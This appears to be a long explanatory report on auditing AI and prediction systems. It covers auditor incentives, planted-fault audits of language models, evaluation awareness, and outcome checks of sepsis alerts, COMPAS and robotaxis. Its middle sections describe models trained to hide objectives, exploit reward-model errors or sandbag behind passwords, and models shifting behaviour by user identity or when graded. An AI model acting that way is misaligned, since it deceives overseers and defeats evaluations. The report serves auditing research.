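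The bonuses started a year later than the rest, which provides some evidence of their effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But the bonuses were not assigned by lottery, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump. The evidence on the repeat readings is weaker still. Audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated at an old-system plant then reported more accurately at such plants, perhaps because they realized that the colleges might come back.

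Duflo and colleagues could rule out that the new system had simply attracted better auditors, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year. Over both years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new system. The firms had evidently been able to report accurately under the old system but had no financial incentive to do so.

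The regulator adopted parts of the reform in guidelines it issued in 2015. The guidelines require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. The guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the readings could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

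Studies without random assignment have found similar results. Raji and colleagues describe research showing that car owners chose lenient emissions testers when they had a choice. They also describe an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that monitors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before. These findings matter for AI because developers, too, have often chosen and paid their own auditors.

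### Searching for a planted fault

Auditing a language model is hard because nobody can list everything that might be wrong with it. To find out how good auditors are at this, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model and ask other people to find it. They call such models *model organisms*, after the laboratory animals that biologists use to study disease.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. During training, developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. The researchers trained a language model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also exploited errors that had appeared only in the documents, so the researchers had given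 it a general objective and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

Four teams then searched for the fault without knowing what it was. Three had access to the model's training data and its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and all three found the fault. They searched the training data, analyzed the model's internal activity, and wrote prompts to draw out information it normally withheld. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it didn't find the fault. This is consistent with the idea that auditors need access to more than a model's replies, but one team's failure is weak evidence, since it might have failed for other reasons. The game also included no models without a planted fault, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

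*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models, and the auditors did much worse. *Sandbagging* means performing below real ability in a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams, and one prepared five models for the other to audit. Two of the models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were innocent. The first team could also give models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

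The searching team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three innocent ones. In a second round of up to 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test answer restored the hidden ability and exposed the model the team had missed. The team still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because the same training sometimes improved innocent models.

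Taylor and colleagues call this worse than chance, but five models are too few to show that. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or fewer 19% of the time. The researchers also decline to estimate detection rates from one team and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game. Their most useful result may be that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. A developer could give every model the extra training before testing its capabilities, without first deciding which ones are sandbagging.

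### Automated auditors

Human teams are too slow to produce reliable detection rates, so researchers have started to automate the search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different planted faults, including flattery, invented citations and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each fault in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from admitting it.

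The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model, using at most one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the fault. A second language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the automated auditor could use | Audits that found the fault |
|---|---|
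| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus adjusting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the openings of many replies for the model to continue | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gives the model many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

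The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, where it had learned to conceal the fault. They worked only because the helper, another language model, wrote many different prompts at once. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

These averages combine results that varied widely with the models' training and the fault. The best tool found the fault in more than 80% of audits when the models had learned it from documents. The gains were much smaller for models trained on example conversations, and they mostly disappeared when those models also had the stronger training in concealment. The most effective tool also depended on the fault. In 64 audits of models that deferred too readily to users, ordinary chat found the fault 17 times, and adding the other agent's summaries raised this to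 41. For a fault involving animal welfare, the same addition lowered the count from 60 to 37.

The scoring is generous too. An auditor that makes ten guesses and is right once gets full credit for the audit, while a real auditor who made nine false accusations would soon lose credibility. Every model in the set had a fault, so a high detection rate doesn't show that the auditor could recognize a model without one.

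Sheshadri and colleagues' results on access seem to conflict with those of Marks and colleagues. Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but the best tools required control over only the model's input text. The successful human teams may have benefited mainly from the training data, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not give their agent. Or the agent may have used its tools poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored good evidence from the tools, mistook it for noise or failed to turn it into the right guess. A more capable agent might benefit more from the same access.

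A newer method requires permission to train the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly training a model on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers can make hidden behaviours appear. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, and the training examples don't have to resemble it closely. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has properly compared it with other auditing methods.

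### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The rate at which auditors find planted faults is useful for real audits only if real faults are about as hard to find. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can damage it in other ways, and the damage may help or hinder the auditor. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reviewed eleven earlier studies and found that all had checked whether the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

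They then re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The models scored 86% as well as the original model on a test of conversation, but they scored only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. The training had taught them to answer with a single "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked one to explain its decision could get no explanation. An ordinary model would have said something that the auditor could follow up.

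Wang and colleagues trained new versions of these models to prefer good answers over bad ones instead of copying examples, which repaired much of the damage. They then tried a common tool, the *logit lens*, which translates a model's internal activity into words. Its success at finding the hidden rule tended to improve most in the models that had regained the most general ability. In a second set of 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. So a damaged model can make an auditing tool look worse than it is. But planting a behaviour can also make it too easy to find. In one group of models trained on documents, traces of the planted behaviour showed up in their internal activity even when they were processing unrelated text.

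One remedy is to move the altered model part of the way back towards the original. If *W*₀ stands for the original weights and *W*₁ for the weights after planting, the new weights are

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *q* *W*₁,

where *q* lies between 0 and 1. A smaller *q* gives a more normal model but a weaker fault. Wang and colleagues also built a set of medical models with more realistic faults, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. There too, an automated auditor's success varied with how much the training had damaged the model.

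Even a well-made model organism has a fault that researchers devised and installed. Taylor and colleagues point out that this could make natural faults seem easier or harder to detect than they are. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might reveal it by reasoning about it openly, or it might adapt to the auditor's methods, which a password-locked model doesn't do. Natural faults may also be weaker, and several may overlap. The detection rates are therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating how many real faults an auditor would miss, and even the ranking of tools can depend on how the researchers trained the models.

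Researchers could partly avoid the problem by running auditing tools on old versions of models whose faults came to light only after release. Those faults arose naturally and are now known. An automated auditor would have to be a model trained before the faults were discovered, because a later model's training data might include reports of them.

### Incentives and skill in the same experiment

The Gujarat experiment mainly tested how incentives affect honest reporting, because the auditors had standard equipment and knew what to measure. The planted-fault studies tested skill and access, and nobody in them gained or lost clients over what they found. Neither kind of study shows how auditors perform when they have to find a subtle fault in a model whose developer does not want it reported.

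The two problems could easily make each other worse. When an auditor in Gujarat lied about a reading, a college could expose the lie within weeks. When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a language model, an outsider can't easily tell whether the auditor lacked skill, had too little access or didn't look hard enough. A lenient auditor of language models would therefore be much safer from punishment than the auditors in Gujarat were.

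Access and independence may also conflict. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, *Scientific American*, September 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warns that auditors who sit among a company's staff make friends there and find it harder to criticize the company. Raji and colleagues describe the opposite risk in a study of an accounting firm's factory inspections. The inspections missed major violations partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

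An experiment could test the effects of both payment and access by giving auditors a mixture of models with and without faults. Researchers would randomly assign each auditor to be hired and paid by either the developer or a central pool, and would separately randomize how much access the auditor gets. If switching to the central pool reduced false reports as much as the Gujarat package did, from about 29% to 5%, roughly 40 independent audits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting smaller effects, or any interaction between payment and access, would take many more audits. The developer would also need a real stake in the result, which is hard to arrange when everyone knows that the fault is artificial.

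### Models that respond to who is asking

Some car makers fitted diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. Language models can pick up similar cues, sometimes without anyone having intended it. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, a study of one such cue, the identity of the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks while changing the name, email address and background of the person the models appeared to be working for.

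They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The models had to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to requests that might be harmful. Each task had 100 items per identity.

The differences were small on average. When the user was a well-known person in AI rather than an ordinary user, estimates of the model's chance of solving a problem were 1.5 percentage points lower, grades out of 10 were 0.11 points lower, and a model's confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 points lower. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer explains part of the effect but probably not all of it.

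For some individuals the shifts were much larger. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by five points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Her result probably overstates the true effect, because it was the most extreme of 280 and the researchers had picked models that showed large effects in a pilot study. But they then tested her name on 24 models from six families, and 22 of them reported less confidence than they did with ordinary users, a statistically significant fall in 16 cases. When they tested all the identities on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, AI safety researchers again dominated the top of the list, but Askell ranked 45th.

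Shifts of this average size would hardly affect an outcome check. If a model's estimates were calibrated for ordinary users, lowering all of them by 1.5 points would add only about 0.0002 to its Brier score. More worryingly, auditors may be among the users for whom the model behaves unusually. Some coding tools include the user's email address in the text they send to the model, so auditors who log in under their own names may identify themselves without noticing. Tests that use invented people and companies can miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the behaviours they tested, but a model that went easier on requests from particular people could do real damage elsewhere.

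A model can also detect signs that it is being tested. Zhong and colleagues searched the written reasoning from their main experiment and found explicit mentions of being evaluated in 1.5% of 14,066 trials. In a comparison across models, the rate was 31% for the older GLM-4.6 but below 3% for the newest GPT and Claude models. Newer models may recognize tests just as often, because their written reasoning is a poor guide to what influences them. Their behaviour shifted with the user's identity even though they rarely mentioned the identity.

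Researchers can directly change a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a forum post about Qwen3.6-27B, used pairs of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with automated grading. Strengthening or weakening that pattern changed how often the model chose violent actions, stated falsehoods or exploited flaws in its scoring. Such interventions can push a model into states it would never reach in normal use, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary tests. The result does suggest that a model's internal representation of how its answers will be graded can affect how safely it behaves.

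Inspectors in other fields deal with this problem by arriving unannounced. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. They cite another in which surprise visits gave better information about care in nursing homes. Chiodo wants AI auditors to do something similar by sampling what a model does when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, told Krywko that sampling interactions at random for people to review can't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, because a sample of ordinary use can show whether a model behaves worse than it did in tests, but only in situations that users have already put it in.

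## Deployed prediction systems compared with outcomes

A system in everyday use makes errors on real cases, so its auditors don't have to plant any. But people act on its predictions, which changes the outcomes. Outsiders have checked hospital alerts and criminal risk scores against what happened, and the makers of automated cars publish their own comparisons. In all three fields, much of the argument has been about which outcomes to count.

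### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis occurs when an extreme reaction to infection damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to a large share of American hospitals, offers a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes.

Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

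In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked this claim against 38,455 stays at their hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed two thirds of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged 183 septic patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 flagged stays.

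Epic and the researchers disagreed about what counted as the outcome. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered little to patients.

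Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but make the model miss even more cases. Raising it would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports on a later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted its scores from the whole stay, but only 62% of the time when they used scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already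 suspected sepsis. An outcome check therefore has to leave out predictions that came too late to be useful.

Other Epic models have had mixed results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the outside studies of five of them:

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside studies | Number of studies |
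|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figure was higher every time, though for deterioration the difference was negligible. Some of the larger gaps may come from which patients were studied. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer, who are probably harder to rank by risk because most of them are seriously ill. The third covered older adults in general and found an AUC of 0.82. Results also varied between hospitals, with the sepsis model's AUC ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

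### The revised sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train further on data from their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's claim held up this time. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same study. The second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

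The model still raises many false alarms, because only 3.3% of the patients had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, a share called the model's *precision*. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

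These results also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic says its model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would lower the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%. That may be too harsh, since a warning could hardly have come earlier, but 60% still overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model catches.

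*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the revised model on 198,494 patient visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Clinicians never saw the scores, so they could not react to them. The researchers compared the scores with outcomes under three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, and the number of sepsis cases among the same patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

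The choice of patients mattered even more than the definition. About 68% of the visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a serious infection. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the definition used to train the model was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

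Auditors also have to choose whether to score patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the revised model when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts. Scoring by patient suits a hospital that wants a list of people to watch during their stay, but a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert needs to know how often alerts are right. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

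Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, while 95 were using the revised one. Switching takes work, and a hospital that has never tested its own model may not know how badly it performs.

### When treatment hides a correct alert

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of those illnesses. The records then show 20 sick patients among 100 alerts, a precision of 20%. Without treatment it would have been 40%, and more effective treatment would lower the measured precision further.

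Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction. If the model affects patients only through its alerts, then

true precision = observed precision + (illnesses prevented ÷ patients flagged).

In the example this gives 20% + 20/100 = 40%. The share of cases caught needs a similar correction. If another 10 patients fall ill without an alert, the model caught 40 cases out of 50, or 80%, rather than the 20 out of 30, or 67%, calculated from the records.

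Nobody can observe how many illnesses treatment prevented, so Ansari and colleagues estimate the number from how much more often doctors have treated patients since they began using the model and how well the treatment works. To estimate how well it works, they need data on everything that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill. A vendor also has an interest in overestimating the benefit and could describe any false alarm as a patient saved.

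Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve the problem because, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out, they are mostly people the model rated as low-risk. A monitor that doesn't account for treatment may therefore falsely indicate that the model has deteriorated. If doctors trust the model so much that they treat everyone it flags, there are no untreated high-risk patients left to check its predictions against. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same bias in models that predict readmission, which arises because hospitals can follow up with the patients most likely to return.

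Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction count as correct. The researchers thought the effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the revised model was introduced and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

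In the worst case, a model harms patients and becomes more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with advanced cancer, then limits it to those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Patients who would have benefited from treatment therefore go without it and die sooner, which makes the model's predictions more accurate.

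Suppose that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and that with treatment, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive six months. If the hospital stops treating the second group and its survival falls to 20%, overall survival drops from 50% to 40%. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was doing well.

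Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* if it changes what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such predictions in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They showed that repeatedly retraining a model on the outcomes it influences can lead to a stable point, where the model fits the resulting data as well as possible and retraining no longer changes it. But a stable model doesn't necessarily lead to the best possible outcomes.

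Suppose a lender charges more interest when its model predicts more defaults, and the higher payments cause some of them. If the default rate is 10% plus half of the predicted rate, a first prediction of 10% leads to a default rate of 15%. Retraining the model to predict 15% raises the default rate to 17.5%, and with further retraining both rates settle at 20%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but half of the defaults happen only because of its predictions. Comparing predictions with outcomes can't detect this, because the predictions helped cause the outcomes.

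### Criminal risk scores

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and how closely to supervise people afterwards. One widely used tool, COMPAS, rates defendants from 1 to 10. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with the county's records of new arrests over the next two years.

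Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black people and 48% of white people as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

The developer, then called Northpointe, replied that a score meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that an automated auditing tool could confirm both sides' claims from the same data, and takes the dispute as a sign that an auditor has to specify the test first.

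The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why both could be right. Let *p* be a group's base rate of rearrest. The false positive rate, which is the share of people flagged among those not rearrested, must equal

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − share of cases missed).

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same share of missed cases, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people, and that in both groups the score has a precision of 60% and misses 40% of those who will be rearrested:

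| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
| All not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

No adjustment to the score can remove the conflict unless the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for one group, but a flag would then mean a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. A judge deciding on release may care most about precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend, while a defendant who would never reoffend cares about the chance of a false flag. Statistics can't determine whose interest should come first, so lawmakers who require bias audits, as New York City does for hiring software, have to choose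 a measure themselves.

Both sides treated a new arrest as if it were a new offence. Police don't catch everyone, and they patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The rearrest rates would be 40% and 25%. A score that matched these rates perfectly would make the second group look much safer than the first, although the two are equally likely to reoffend.

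The economist Matias Barenstein reported in 2019 that ProPublica's data also included some people whose two-year follow-up was not yet over, but only if they had already been rearrested. This error raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. The false positive rates hardly changed, because they cover only people who were not rearrested, but the precision that both sides quoted was too high.

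### Learning what would have happened

Courts have the same trouble with selective labels as lenders, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues warn that filling in the missing outcomes with those of similar defendants who were released can mislead, because judges see things that are missing from the data. A judge may have jailed a man because of how he behaved in court, which would make him riskier than his record suggests.

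The paper's solution relies on differences between judges. Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear in court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and counts the 10 that the model rates riskiest as jailed. If 7 of those 10 had failed to appear, the model would have released 80 people with 11 failures, three fewer than the strict judge.

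This method works because the researcher knows the outcome for all 90 defendants. It can't test a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge jailed. It also fails if some judges get harder cases than others, for instance because they work at night.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied similar methods to bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that a model could prevent up to 25% of crime by defendants awaiting trial without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. These estimates come from simulations that assume judges would follow the model, so they measure how well the model predicts rather than what a court would gain by adopting it.

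A more direct method is to ignore a random sample of the model's predictions. A lender could approve 200 randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject. If 25% of them defaulted, the lender would know the default rate among such applicants to within about six percentage points. At a loss of $5,000 per default, the test would cost about $250,000, minus interest from those who repaid.

A hospital can do the equivalent by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients. Ansari and colleagues say this gives accurate estimates but is hard to defend once clinicians rely on the model, because patients without alerts may get worse care. The objection is weaker before a hospital has adopted a model, or when nobody knows whether its alerts help. The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by running before the hospitals had decided whether to use the model.

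Randomized trials can also test whether a prediction is useful, which its accuracy alone doesn't show. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a trial of an early warning system based on Epic's first sepsis model in a Cleveland hospital's emergency department. The system alerted clinicians and pharmacists about roughly half of some 600 flagged patients. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. One small trial is limited evidence, but it suggests that even a model with a poor AUC can help if staff have a good way of responding to it.

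### Automated cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its central claim is that they crash less often than human drivers would on the same roads. In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo analyzed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver through January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark. For the 96 million miles driven through June 2025, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury.

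Crashes with injuries are frequent enough for this kind of check, but deaths are too rare. RAND calculated that the check would require 275 million miles without a death. Even the figure for serious injuries is based on a handful of Waymo crashes, so it is much less precise than the figure for all injuries.

Waymo counts its own crashes and miles, but it can't easily leave out a serious crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021, and it publishes the reports. Waymo also publishes a list of its crashes, which outsiders can match with NHTSA's. In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the rules, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and exempting crashes that cause only minor damage. The rules don't require companies to report their mileage, so the public still largely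 depends on Waymo for the miles used to calculate its crash rate.

The human benchmark takes more judgement. Waymo's researchers start from police reports of crashes in the areas where its taxis operate. They leave out motorways, where the taxis carried almost no passengers in this period, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. They also correct for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported, and correcting for these raises the human rate of crashes with injuries by 47%. Without this correction, the 80% reduction Waymo claims would be about 71%.

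The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it shows that Waymo's taxis do better than the average driver, but not that they do better than a sober person in a new car. Insurance records partly address this. In a 2024 study, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Claims come from people outside the company who want compensation, so Waymo can't control the count, although its staff helped write the study.

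A system with a low crash rate can still have a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used footage from cameras on its buses to report about 20 cases in which Waymo's taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software in December to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt, so none of these cases would have appeared in a comparison of injuries.

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, illustrates the risk of relying mainly on a company for information about its own crashes. In September 2023 it announced that its driverless cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in a comparable setting. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

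Cruise's first written report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Employees played a video of the crash in meetings with officials but didn't point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted the video. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to pay another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

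An audit that only counted crashes would not have caught the omission, because Cruise did report the crash. The missing detail was the most important one for safety because it showed that the car could fail to recognize a person trapped underneath it. Regulators eventually got the full video, but a reporting rule works better if regulators can collect the raw recordings directly.

### Where outcome checks work best

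Outcome checks have worked best where the events are frequent, someone other than the developer records them, and there is a fair comparison group. The studies of the sepsis model had thousands of cases, and hospitals kept the records for their own purposes. The comparison was weaker because the AUC depended heavily on which patients and moments the researchers included. Waymo's injury rate meets all three conditions reasonably well, although the company supplies the mileage and builds the benchmark. COMPAS had many cases and public records, but the records were of arrests, which depend partly on police decisions.

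Outsiders often can't get such records. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies along with audits by journalists, regulators and others. They found that auditors with no formal link to a company typically struggle to get the information they need, and that only some audits lead to changes such as a recall, a redesign or a new policy. The Michigan researchers could check Epic's claim because their own hospital used the model and stored every score, but a patient who suspected the alerts were unreliable would have had no way to find out.

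## Scoring the forecasts and work reports of language models

Epic's sepsis model produces only one kind of claim, a score for a patient's risk, whereas a language model produces claims in ordinary language about almost anything, and usually nobody records whether they were right. Auditors need to agree on what counts as a failure before they can score such a system.

### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposed a standard that would prohibit AI systems from stating *negligent falsehoods*. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when AI systems of the time could feasibly have recognized this. The standard would apply regardless of the system's intentions or beliefs. Evans and colleagues thought beliefs would be too hard to establish, and that a rule against insincerity could lead developers, even by accident, to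 train systems that sincerely believe convenient falsehoods.

They suggested two kinds of institution to apply the standard. Certification bodies would test a system before its release, and adjudication bodies would judge statements that people challenged afterwards. In one version, an adjudicator scores a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, using everything known by then. A set of benchmark AI systems, trained to predict the adjudicator's scores, also rates the statement. The statement counts as negligent only if both scores are below a threshold.

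Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and a shop's AI assistant says that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type. If the adjudicator's score is 0.1 and the benchmark's is 0.2, the assistant was negligent. If the benchmark's score is instead 0.7, perhaps because the manufacturer had published false test results, the mistake was excusable. The standard would become stricter as the benchmark systems improved.

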